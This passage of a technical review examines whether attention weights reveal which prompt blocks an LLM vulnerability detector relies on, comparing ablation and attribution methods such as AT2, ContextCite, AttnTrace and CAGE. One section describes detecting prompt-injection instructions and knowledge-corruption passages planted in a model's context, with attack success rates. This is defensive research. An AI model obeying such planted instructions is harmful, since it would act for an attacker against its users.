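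It's also unclear what Dangal and Shakya measured. They report the effects as changes in "degradation" without defining the term for this experiment. Elsewhere they use it both for the decline in attention over distance and for worse predictions, and only worse predictions would show a change in the model's behaviour.

One of their two further arguments is that inserting commas between clauses helped prediction, or at least did less damage than inserting random words, while increasing attention to existing punctuation didn't help. They explain that a new comma creates a new position where the model can collect information, while extra attention only amplifies what existing positions contain. This is plausible and fits Allchin's chains, where the model did part of the processing at earlier positions. But the random words were inserted at random places, so the commas' advantage may have come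 from their placement between clauses. Raising attention in every layer also changes what the existing positions contain, rather than only amplifying it.

The other argument compares how well two models retrieved one of four invented names. With the name 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B ranked it above the other three 84.0% of the time, and Llama 3.2 1B did so 58.5% of the time. Dangal and Shakya say this is the opposite of what they would expect from the decline in attention. But in their measurements, attention at this distance had fallen by 82% in OPT and by 90% in Llama, so the model that kept more attention on distant text also retrieved the name more often. Both models did better at longer distances, where attention was lower, which does count against a simple link between attention and retrieval. However, Dangal and Shakya acknowledge that moving the name further back also changed the spacing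 between the facts.

Other work has found that raising attention to a relevant block can change a model's behaviour. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes several methods that improve instruction following by increasing attention to the instruction. Its own method, InstaBoost, adds a constant to the scores of the instruction's tokens at every head, much as Dangal and Shakya did for function words. Another method, SpotLight, picks the constant so that the instruction always gets at least a chosen share of the attention. Since the mechanism is the same in each case, the difference in results probably depends largely on which tokens receive the extra attention.

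Even if giving a block more attention makes the model rely on it more, that doesn't show that the block's original share measured how much the model relied on it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) illustrates this with a representative failure in which a user's instruction conflicts with a higher-priority one. Attention concentrated on the user's instruction, as one would expect if the model was following it. But the paper also points out that a token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight, which limits what moving attention can do. In the previous section's example, the code token pushed the answer towards "No", so giving it more attention would strengthen that effect, even if an analyst hoped it would reveal a flaw.

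### When attention and dependence agree

Attention shares and masking results agree best when the answer sits in one place, nothing else in the prompt closely resembles it, and the model retrieves it directly from the answer position. These conditions hold in Allchin's lookups with a single matching record and in the test from *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025), where a model had to find one planted piece of information in a long text. Hiding the tokens containing that information from attention while the model generated its answer cut accuracy to 3.7% or lower.

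Harder tasks can also produce agreement. Allchin made the chain task stricter by shuffling the order of the records and adding two false chains to each prompt, so a model had to follow the whole chain to answer. For a model trained on this version, a selector that imitated attention at the answer position reached 97% accuracy, compared with 99% to 100% for a selector trained on the correct records. On the easier version, a model that could see only the last record of a chain often took a shortcut and copied the value from it. Attention may be more informative when a task leaves a model fewer ways to get the answer, though this evidence comes from one small model.

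How useful attention shares are as evidence depends on the question being asked as much as on the task. In Allchin's pretrained models, the two most attended records nearly always included the current one once the sink was excluded, but their order was unreliable. An attention ranking may therefore work as a shortlist of blocks to test, even when it can't show which one the model relied on most. A shortlist is more useful with hundreds of records than with VulTriage's four blocks, which are few enough to test individually.

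VulTriage's task also looks more like the cases where attention was a poor guide to what the model relied on, since a verdict requires comparing blocks. The model may also attend closely to a retrieved catalogue entry and then reject it, much as Qwen attended to obsolete records and then ignored them.

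## Can chosen or reweighted heads do better than an average?

An average over heads counts every head equally, whether or not it retrieves anything from the prompt. Allchin's results on two-step questions suggest that this loses information, since one selected head found the needed records far better than all the heads combined. If few heads retrieve context, the average mostly describes the others. For example, if 5% of a model's heads increase their attention to a block from 10% to 60%, the block's average share rises by only 2.5 percentage points, and a small shift in the other 95% of heads could cancel that.

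### Heads that copy from the context

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads that do the fetching. They used a "needle in a haystack" test, where a model must answer a question by repeating a sentence (the needle) hidden in a long unrelated text. A head copies a token if the model generates a token from the needle while the head's largest attention weight falls on that same token in the needle. With $k$ as the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ as the set that head $h$ copies,

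$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

They averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, in models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored zero, and only 3% to 6% scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head.

Wu and colleagues then disabled heads to test whether the high-scoring ones mattered. Without the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 on the needle test. Disabling random other heads did much less damage. On questions about recent news articles, disabling retrieval heads in a Mistral model cut F1 by up to 23.1%. Disabling them made little difference when the model gave short answers from memorized knowledge, as one would expect if these heads retrieve information from the context.

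*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out, though, that the score can miss heads that retrieve by meaning, for instance when a model paraphrases a passage. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses the score to find retrieval heads. But a model that answers "Yes" to a question about a buffer overflow isn't copying anything from a catalogue entry, so a head that compares the entry with the code could score zero.

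Many retrieval heads are also active only some of the time. In one Llama model, 12 heads copied at least one token in every test, while weaker ones were active only for certain words or contexts. So even within one model, a fixed list of useful heads is a simplification.

### Weighting heads to detect unsupported answers

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, let a classifier decide how much each head should count. They wanted to detect answers that go beyond the supplied text. For every head, they computed a "lookback ratio",

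$$\text{LR} = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{context}}}{\bar{a}_{\text{context}} + \bar{a}_{\text{new}}}$$

where $\bar{a}_{\text{context}}$ is the average attention weight on a token of the prompt and $\bar{a}_{\text{new}}$ the average on a token of the answer so far. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so each stretch of its output gives 1,024 ratios. A logistic regression turns them into a probability that the stretch is faithful to the context. GPT-4o supplied the training labels, and it agreed with human judgement 97% of the time on a sample of 70 summaries.

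The table gives results for classifiers trained on one task and tested on the other. AUROC is 50 for guessing and 100 for perfect separation of supported and unsupported text.

| Heads used | Trained on questions, tested on summaries | Trained on summaries, tested on questions |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 | 85.3 | 82.0 |
| 100 with the largest coefficients of either sign | 82.8 | 81.1 |
| 10 with the largest coefficients of either sign | 71.2 | 79.2 |
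| 10 with the most positive coefficients | 65.1 | 66.3 |
| 10 with the most negative coefficients | 59.5 | 66.4 |

The full classifier did about as well as one that used the model's hidden vectors, which contain far more information. These figures are for stretches of text already marked as supported or unsupported. AUROC fell to about 66 with a sliding window of eight tokens, which a running system would need.

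A negative coefficient means that an unsupported answer is *more* likely when that head attends more to the context and the other heads stay the same. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that such heads keep the answer consistent with itself and should be attending to the new text. Coefficients can also turn negative simply because heads are correlated, but the classifiers did need heads of both signs to work well. An average gives every head the same positive weight, so useful signals can cancel.

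However, the labels in Lookback Lens record whether the output is correct given the context. They don't measure reliance, because a model can rely heavily on a passage that it misreads. The ratio also treats the context as a single unit, so it doesn't distinguish between blocks. Learning which heads reveal reliance on a particular source requires labels that come from removing sources.

### Average attention works for some models

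*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) directly compared average attention with removal effects. Its method deletes random subsets of the sentences in the context and records how likely the model still is to give its original response. It then fits a linear model with one weight per sentence and uses that weight as the sentence's score. Usually only a few sentences matter, so the fitting procedure pushes most of the weights to zero. The method therefore needs fewer runs, and 32 were enough in an example with 98 sentences.

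A comparison baseline that scored each sentence by its tokens' attention weights, averaged over all heads and layers, came close to ContextCite on question answering and summarization for Llama-3-8B but did quite poorly for Phi-3-mini. A chart of average attention would look equally informative for both models, and the difference showed up only in the ablations.

### Learning one coefficient per head

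Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried to repair this in 2025 with AT2, short for Attribution with Attention. It starts with the attention that each head gives a source, where a source can be a token, a sentence or a whole passage. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, write $A_s^{(\ell,h)}$ for the total weight on source $s$, averaged over the positions that predict the response. The source's score is

$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_s^{(\ell,h)}$$

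with one learned coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head. If all the coefficients are equal and positive, this ranks sources in the same order as average attention.

A made-up model with three heads shows what the coefficients can do.

| | Coefficient | Code | Control | Knowledge | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Head B | 2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
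| Head C | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Average attention | | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| AT2 score | | 0.605 | 0.105 | 0.13 | 0.205 |

Average attention ranks knowledge first because two of the three heads give it the most attention. AT2 ranks code first because, in training, head B's attention predicted the effect of hiding a source, while the other two heads' attention hardly did.

The coefficients come from the following procedure:

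1. Run the model on a training prompt, keep its response, and record every head's attention to every source.
2. Hide a random half or so of the sources by attention masking in all layers and heads. Each source has an even chance of being hidden.
3. Run the model again and record the probability of the original response, on a logit scale.
4. Add up the scores of the sources that stayed visible. This sum is AT2's prediction.
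5. Repeat with 32 random masks, and adjust the coefficients so that the predictions correlate better with the recorded probabilities.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000 training examples, so the procedure took about 64,000 runs. Training starts with equal coefficients, which is the same as average attention, and improves from there. After training, scoring a new response requires no further ablations.

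Training optimizes only for correlation, which wouldn't change if all the coefficients were multiplied by ten. AT2 scores can therefore rank sources, but a score of 0.6 doesn't correspond to any particular fall in the response's probability.

### Two measures of a good score

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated AT2 with two measures that they had also used for ContextCite. The top-$k$ drop removes the $k$ sources with the highest scores and measures how much less likely the original response becomes:

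$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without the top } k)$$

where $X$ is the input and $Y$ the response. If hiding the top source cuts the probability of "Yes" from 0.8 to 0.4, the top-1 drop is log 2, or about 0.69. A bigger drop means that the method found sources that mattered more.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) also tests the rest of the ranking. It is the rank correlation, across many random masks, between the predicted effect of each mask, which is the sum of the visible sources' scores, and the actual probability. A method that finds the most important source but orders the others badly can have a high top-1 drop and a mediocre LDS.

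Both measures use the effects of removing sources as ground truth. AT2 learns to predict those same effects, so any weakness in the ablations also affects AT2. Removing random combinations of sources does help with duplicated facts, which removing one source at a time can miss. The masks hide both copies about a quarter of the time, so both can get credit.

### How AT2 compared

The tests covered Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and three kinds of question answering, with 400 examples from each dataset. AT2 did better than average attention and a gradient method on both measures. It did about as well as ContextCite's approach, which fits a separate linear model to each example using many ablations. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention again performed poorly.

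In one example, Phi-3.5-mini had to find the shortest of a kicker's three field goals in a match report. One head attended to the three distances, "27", "21" and "25", while two others attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. The head with the highest AT2 coefficient attended to tokens that looked relevant to the answer. Average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

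Cohen-Wang and colleagues also applied AT2 to DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out intermediate thoughts before it answers. The sources were pieces of those thoughts, along with any supplied context, and the target was a sentence of the final answer. AT2 again beat average attention and gradients, and it roughly matched ablations, which require more compute. It therefore predicts which thoughts would affect the final answer if the model could no longer attend to them. This does not establish whether the thoughts truthfully describe the model's reasoning.

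*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* gives exact scores for nearly the same method on images. Its method divides each image into regions, learns one weight per head from 32 random masks on each of 2,000 examples, and predicts the effect of hiding regions. The table shows averages over five kinds of task.

| Method | Qwen3-VL-8B: LDS | Qwen3-VL-8B: top-5 drop | GLM-4.1V-9B: LDS | GLM-4.1V-9B: top-5 drop |
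|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Input gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Learned weights on heads | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Random scores reach an LDS of 0.31 rather than 0, probably because positive scores have a larger sum when more regions are visible, and a model given more of the picture is more likely to repeat its original answer. Average attention's 0.40 is poor compared with that baseline. The learned version uses attention from the same heads, so the attention weights contained much information about influence that averaging loses. Replacing the linear formula with larger neural networks did not improve the results.

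AT2 has limits that more training wouldn't remove. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that its features capture the separate effect of each source but not interactions between sources. This could matter a lot in vulnerability detection, where a catalogue entry may be useful only alongside the code it describes. They also point out that attention contributes to the whole predicted distribution. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, whichever word it then produces. Similarly, a head might carry evidence for "Yes" in one prompt and for "No" in another, but AT2 gives it the same coefficient in both.

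### Why the coefficients belong to one model

The heads with large learned coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread fairly evenly through Llama-3.1-8B and the DeepSeek model. Keeping only the middle layers, as Tang and colleagues did, might therefore suit Phi-3.5-mini but discard much of the signal in the other two.

Models can't share coefficients directly, even when they have the same number of layers and heads. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared lookback values in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, and found a correlation of 0.04 across the 1,024 matching positions. For example, the value for layer 30, head 13 was near the maximum in Llama and near zero in Mistral. Wu and colleagues likewise found correlations below 0.1 between the retrieval scores of different model families. Within a family, the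 correlation between a base model and its fine-tuned versions was above 0.8, so coefficients may carry over to a fine-tuned copy, though this needs testing.

A classifier trained on one model can be used on another, though less accurately, by translating between the models' ratios. Chuang and colleagues fitted a regression that reconstructs the 1,024 ratios of Llama 2 7B from the 1,600 of the 13B version, then applied the smaller model's classifier. AUROC was 73.5 when the classifier moved from questions to summaries, compared with 84.0 for one trained on the larger model. LEMON is a network designed so that the order of the heads doesn't matter, and it can monitor models it never saw in training. It detects unsupported answers and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), but it doesn't score blocks by influence.

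Users of AT2 need coefficients for the model they are using. The package's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, has ready-made sets for a few popular models, such as Phi-4-mini.

### Averaging only the most attended tokens

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the average over heads but changes the average over tokens. It is designed to find text that an attacker has planted in a long context, either as an instruction (prompt injection) or a false statement (knowledge corruption). Wang, Geng and colleagues noticed that attention within a passage collects on a few tokens, often periods, and that the weights on the rest are noisy, so they score each passage by the mean weight of its five most attended tokens.

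Keeping tokens such as periods is almost the opposite of deleting suspected sinks. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model uses these tokens to gather the content of a sentence. If so, strong attention to a period may be attention to the sentence before it. They don't test this directly. Averaging five tokens instead of all of them raised precision by 10% in one setting.

Attention also gets diluted when several passages lead the model towards the same output. To counter this, AttnTrace computes the scores on a random 40% of the passages and averages them over 30 such draws. Like an ablation, this reruns the model with parts of the context missing, but it measures attention instead of the change in output.

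The next table shows, for Llama-3.1-8B, what fraction of the five passages each method flagged were planted. The first three datasets contain planted instructions, and the last three contain false statements.

| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
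| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

AT2 did better than average attention at finding instructions but worse at finding false statements. Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons: attention is diluted, and the useful heads differ between tasks. The second seems more likely, because dilution should also hurt average attention. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found that coefficients from a general dataset worked about as well as task-specific ones, but they tested ordinary questions and summaries, not passages written to mislead.

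The comparison also counts a passage as correct if an attacker planted it, whether or not the model used it. If five false passages support the same answer, the model might rely on only two, and a method that correctly ranked the other three low would lose precision. AttnTrace's high scores therefore don't establish that it measures reliance better than ContextCite does. A removal test gives AttnTrace some direct support. With three planted passages per question on NQ, the attacks succeeded 49% of the time, and deleting the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest reduced the success rate to 4%.

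### What a four-block study would need

Ideally, a study of VulTriage's blocks would measure attention in the model that gives the verdicts. AttnTrace suggests that another model's attention might serve as a proxy. It used Llama-3.1-8B's attention to find instructions planted in GPT-4o-mini's context, and this worked about as well as finding those planted in Llama's own. Removing the flagged passages cut the attack's success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 82% to 1%. But the planted instructions spelled out the wrong answer, so almost any competent model would connect the two, whereas a "Yes" verdict can't be traced so obviously to one block.

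Scoring each block by its five most attended tokens would stop boilerplate from lowering a catalogue entry's score. It would also favour long blocks, which have more chances to contain a few extreme weights. For planted instructions, AttnTrace mostly avoids this problem because it cuts the context into 100-word pieces.

To use AT2, the researchers would have to train coefficients on vulnerability prompts, with the model's own verdict as the response. Tokens or sentences would make better training sources than whole blocks, because four blocks allow only 16 combinations of hidden and visible. Cohen-Wang and colleagues came closest to testing AT2 on blocks when they used it to discard whole passages in HotpotQA. This improved the model's answers more than choosing passages by average attention or by 32 ablations per question. In a four-block study, the researchers would still have to check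 the scores against real removals on prompts not used for training, and report whether the scores beat both average attention and a ranking by block length.

That check makes the attention scores hard to justify for so few blocks. Running all 16 combinations of blocks on the 262 functions in VulTriage's ablation would take 4,192 runs and measure reliance directly. The 64,000 runs that AT2 needs for training would cover every combination for 4,000 prompts. AT2 becomes worthwhile for finding which sentence of the knowledge block mattered in each of many thousands of prompts, because a block with 30 sentences has about a billion combinations.

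## What can attention shares show about memory and reasoning?

A language model can answer from what it learned in training as well as from its prompt, but attention shares cover only the prompt. If someone asks for the capital of Italy after four paragraphs about cooking, the paragraphs' rescaled shares will still sum to 100%, even though the model needs none of them to answer.

This could matter for VulTriage, because the weakness catalogue is public and GPT-4o probably learned much of it in training. The search for catalogue entries also starts from GPT-4o's prediction of the flaw. When GPT-4o finds no flaw, the system retrieves a generic entry instead. The Knowledge block may therefore often contain a textbook account of something GPT-4o had already learned or predicted.

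### When the model already knows the answer

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tests how attribution scores change when a model learns the content of its context. It compares four methods. ContextCite, described earlier, removes random sets of passages. AttriBoT approximates the effect of removing each passage. TracLLM searches long contexts by removing parts of them. TokenShapley divides credit among tokens using the model's internal vectors.

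They assembled 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six passages. Three passages came from documents used to fine-tune the model, and three from held-out documents. They scored the passages before and after fine-tuning, so the context stayed the same while the model's knowledge changed.

The rankings changed a lot. Trinh and colleagues measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which weights the top of the ranking most heavily and is about 1 for identical rankings. Across the four methods and three models, the scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.32, so some rankings were barely more alike than random ones. Part of the change may be noise in the methods or a general effect of fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on unrelated text would be a useful control.

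The next table gives the overlap for Qwen3-32B and the results of two tests on the model before fine-tuning. The "benefit" is how much higher accuracy was with the full context than with no context.

| Method | Overlap of rankings before and after | Benefit kept with only the top three passages | Benefit lost without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.56 | 78% | 19% |
| TokenShapley | 0.46 | 84% | 24% |
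| AttriBoT | 0.47 | 78% | 24% |
| TracLLM | 0.37 | 100% | 44% |

The top three passages alone provided nearly all the benefit, but removing them took away less than half of it because the other three could often replace them. Knowledge stored in the model's weights can replace a passage in the same way. After fine-tuning, scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted downwards, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly.

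Trinh and colleagues consider the lower scores unfaithful, since a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned its content. That is a reasonable standard for a system that has to show users its evidence. But the lower scores seem right as a measure of reliance, because removing the passage no longer changes the answer. They don't mean that the passage is irrelevant. This resembles the earlier case of two blocks that state the same fact, except that one copy is in the weights, where editing the prompt can't delete it.

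The researchers also tried to use the scores to label each passage as something the model had learned or something it knew only from the context. The best result was 52% correct, against 50% by chance. They had to make up their own labelling rules, but no cutoff on the scores worked much better than guessing. The labels record where each passage came from, which isn't quite the same as what the model used. The models may also have seen material similar to the held-out documents in their original training.

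None of the four methods uses attention shares, which could err in the opposite direction by overstating how much a model relies on a passage. If a passage repeats facts the model learned in training, it might receive a high share even though removing it would not change the output.

### Dividing an answer between text and memory

Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2025), in *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)*, try to measure how much of an answer comes from memory. Their method, LEA, assigns each token of a response to the question, the retrieved text or the model's internal knowledge. It assigns a token to the question if the token's vector at layer 0, before any attention has taken place, is a linear combination of the vectors in the question. If the vector is a linear combination only when the retrieved text is included, LEA assigns the token to the retrieved text, and otherwise to internal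 knowledge. In one example, LEA assigned 13% of a response to the question, 61% to the retrieved text and 26% to internal knowledge.

Fayyazi and colleagues asked three models how an attacker could exploit each of 500 serious vulnerabilities, which the questions identified only by number in a public register. With each question, the models received the official description, a generic explanation of the register, or no additional text. The researchers then ignored common words and any tokens that the retrieved text hadn't made more probable. With a cutoff of 12% to 13% for the retrieved text's portion, their method, LEA, distinguished answers based on the official description from the others with 92.7% to 96.7% accuracy, depending on the model.

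This is a good result for detecting whether an answer uses the retrieved text, but LEA seems to be a much simpler test than its mathematics suggests. It mostly checks whether the same token has already appeared in the question or the retrieved text. This is because position information enters these models during the attention calculation, so a token has the same layer-0 vector wherever it appears. The vectors have thousands of entries, so those of a few hundred different tokens will almost always be linearly independent. Apart from the filter, which uses the model's probabilities, the test would give nearly the same result for an answer written by a person.

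When the researchers supplied the description of a *different* vulnerability, the results looked almost the same as with the correct description. Word overlap helps to explain this too, because the models accepted the wrong text and based their answers on it. LEA could show that an answer followed the retrieved text, but not that the text was about the right vulnerability.

The "internal knowledge" category also includes things the model made up. Without retrieval, Gemma-3-27B described one vulnerability as a flaw in VMware's server software, when it was really in a WordPress plugin. LEA assigned 73% of that answer to internal knowledge.

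When the retrieved text states a fact that the model has already learned, LEA tends to attribute the answer to the text, while a removal test may attribute almost none of it to the text. LEA would not help with VulTriage's verdicts. "Yes" and "No" presumably both appear in the instructions, so LEA would attribute the whole answer to the question.

### Attending to a passage and contradicting it

An older method looks for memory inside the model's calculation. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied answers that conflict with retrieved documents or go beyond them, even though the documents are correct. They used two scores:

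- The context score takes the 10% of context tokens that a head attends to most and measures how similar their final vectors are to the vector of the token being generated.
- The knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward sublayer changes the model's provisional prediction of the next token. Earlier research suggests that these sublayers store much of what a model learned in training.

In Llama 2 7B, unsupported answers had lower context scores in 1,006 of 1,024 heads and higher knowledge scores in the later layers. To test whether the model had failed to attend to the right passage, Sun, Zang and colleagues found the passage it attended to most when it produced an unsupported statement and asked GPT-4o whether that passage was relevant to the conflict. It was relevant in 77.5% of cases, so they concluded that the model usually attended to the right information but lost it later in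 the calculation.

The 77.5% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often GPT-4o would have accepted a random passage from the same document. Feed-forward sublayers also process information from the context, so a large change in the prediction needn't come from memory. Still, the result is a reason for caution about retrieved knowledge in particular, because a passage can receive a high attention share even when the answer contradicts it.

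### A block that another model run has written

VulTriage's Explain block raises a different problem, because GPT-4o writes it from the source code. Tang and colleagues ask GPT-4o to describe operations such as input handling and memory access, and to treat variable names and comments as signs of the programmer's intent. They also tell it to describe only behaviour it can observe in the code.

Suppose a function checks that a length is at most 64, then copies that many bytes plus a terminating zero into a 64-byte buffer. The explanation could just repeat that the function checks the length before copying. It could add a useful inference, that the terminating zero may not fit. Or it could introduce an error, that the check prevents an overflow, perhaps because of a misleading comment in the code. In all three cases, the verdict might depend heavily on the explanation, and the explanation could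 receive the same share of attention.

However, the effect of removing the explanation would depend on what it contains. If it only repeats the code, the verdict may not change. If it contains a correct inference, the model may miss the flaw without it, and if it contains an error, removing it may correct the verdict. An average over many prompts would combine these effects, so although the ablation results suggest that the explanations helped GPT-4o overall, some could still have caused errors.

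GPT-4o wrote the explanation in a separate run, so attention from the verdict to the explanation can't show which lines of code GPT-4o used to write it.

### Following influence through generated text

A similar problem arises within a single run when a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The answer may depend mostly on the last step, which depends on earlier steps, which depend on the prompt. AT2 can score intermediate thoughts by their influence on the answer, but these scores don't show which parts of the prompt the thoughts depend on.

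Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method called CAGE that does. It can start from any attribution method that scores how much each earlier piece of text influenced each generated one. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence sum to 1. It then multiplies the scores along every path from a prompt sentence to the answer and adds up the paths. With the rescaled scores in a matrix $A$, the total influences are

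$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The power of $A$ is the number of steps in a path. The series ends because a sentence can only influence later ones.

Suppose a model writes one reasoning step before its verdict. The step gets 0.9 of its influence from the code and 0.1 from the knowledge block. The verdict gets 0.1 of its influence directly from the code, 0.3 from the knowledge block and 0.6 from the step. Direct attribution leaves out the step, so it ranks knowledge ahead of code by three to one. CAGE includes the influence that passes through the step, which gives the code 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and the knowledge block 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36, so the code ranks first.

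Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic word problems padded with irrelevant sentences. They measured the fraction of needed sentences whose score was within 50% of an equal share. The table shows this "coverage" for starting scores obtained by removing sentences and for those obtained by multiplying attention by a gradient-based score.

| Starting scores | Method | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
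|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing sentences | direct | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Removing sentences | CAGE | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Attention × gradients | direct | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Attention × gradients | CAGE | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

CAGE raised coverage by 40% on average, and by up to 134%, across five kinds of starting score and four models. It did better than direct attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons. The gains were large when the starting scores came from removing sentences, but in three of the four models they were small or absent when the scores came from attention. Coverage assumes that the model should rely about equally on every needed sentence, which may not be true.

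Walker and Ewetz also removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original output became less likely. CAGE's order did better than the direct one in every reported comparison, by an average of 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on two other datasets. This is stronger evidence that tracing influence through intermediate steps helps, because the test doesn't depend on anyone's view of what the model should have used.

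CAGE gets these results with some strong assumptions:

- Influence is never negative. If a bounds check pushed the model towards "No" but the verdict was "Yes", CAGE would give the check no credit for its opposing effect.
- The prompt accounts for everything. The influences on each sentence sum to 1, so the prompt's final scores for the answer also sum to 1, even if the model remembered the answer.
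- Influence passes on in fixed proportions. If 90% of a step's influence came from the code, CAGE assigns 90% of the step's effect to the code, even if the verdict used only the part that came from the knowledge block.

Walker and Ewetz got worse results when they allowed negative scores or didn't require scores to sum to 1, so these rules are practical compromises. CAGE also doesn't measure whether a step is correct. If the model misreads the code and bases its verdict on the mistake, CAGE rightly credits the code with influencing the verdict, but a reader might think the model had understood the code.

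To apply this approach to VulTriage, an analyst would need separate scores for the run that wrote the explanation and the run that gave the verdict. With scores from the second run alone, CAGE would treat the explanation as an original source.

### Do late layers show what matters at the decision?

Layers also come in a sequence, and it is tempting to read them as steps in an argument. VulTriage's control information received relatively more attention in late layers, which Tang and colleagues took as a sign that structure is more useful near the decision. For this to follow, several things have to be true:

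1. The model works through the problem roughly in the order of its layers, and the "late" group (layers 21 to 26 of 36) is close to the point where it decides.
2. Heads that attend to the control information in those layers retrieve facts about structure.
3. Those facts then affect the verdict.

Some evidence supports reading layers as stages. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the vector for "Italy" with the one for "France" at different layers. The models answered "Paris" when the replacement was made in the earlier layers, but still answered "Rome" when it was made in the top third. By then, the information needed for the answer had already passed from that position to others. *KVComm* (2025) similarly reports that the vector at the last position mattered most in the later layers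 of two Llama models.

But this kind of staging counts against the conclusion about control information, as the *METER* masking results do, because attention in late layers may come after the model has gathered what it needs. How early this happens depends on the task and the model. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz stopped updating the vectors of earlier tokens partway through the network, three models still answered questions about capitals equally well if about half of the layers had already run. On questions about a paragraph, Mistral 7B needed 30 of its 32 layers. Skipping attention in the upper layers reduced a mathematics model to chance on simple sums. A vulnerability verdict could resemble any of these cases.

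He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, provide more specific evidence from the base version of Qwen3-8B, the model whose attention Tang and colleagues examined. They gave it short prompts containing a name and asked for the name, while blocking attention to the name in eight consecutive layers at a time. Blocking it in the first half of the model caused few or no errors, but blocking it just past the middle or at the end caused many. Between those two regions, around layer 24, blocking it caused almost no errors in four of the five kinds of prompt.

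VulTriage's late group therefore includes the region that mattered least for copying, and its analysis leaves out the layers at the end that were important. Copying a name is much easier than judging code, and eight-layer windows show only roughly where attention matters. But the experiment shows that in nearly the same model, attention doesn't become steadily more important towards the output.

The early layers also mattered, though less directly. When He and colleagues stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, the model often gave a related answer, such as "George" instead of "Orwell". On the two kinds of prompt where the model most often failed completely, allowing this attention in only layers 5 and 6 restored many of the exact answers. VulTriage's analysis starts at layer 9, so it would miss this effect too.

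The same late-layer pattern could arise even if structure plays no special role. If attention to control information stayed at 0.05 while attention to the other three blocks fell from 0.45 to 0.20, its share of the four would double from 10% to 20%. The attention sinks and mixed-in code information discussed earlier could also raise the block's share, and the model might attend to the control information in late layers without using it.

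### A study that removes the parts it names

*Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026) studies vulnerability detection using interventions as well as attention. The researchers gave Gemma-2-2b, a small model with 26 layers, 236 vulnerable and 236 safe functions from PrimeVul. They compared how strongly each head concentrated its attention on a few tokens in the two groups. The five heads with the largest differences all had more concentrated attention on safe code. The researchers call these heads "safety detectors" and propose that the model recognizes safe patterns, such as bounds checks, and calls code vulnerable when it doesn't find them.

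They then disabled parts of the model and retested functions it had classified correctly. For whole layers, they replaced the activations with their averages.

| Part disabled | Vulnerable functions still right | Safe functions still right |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
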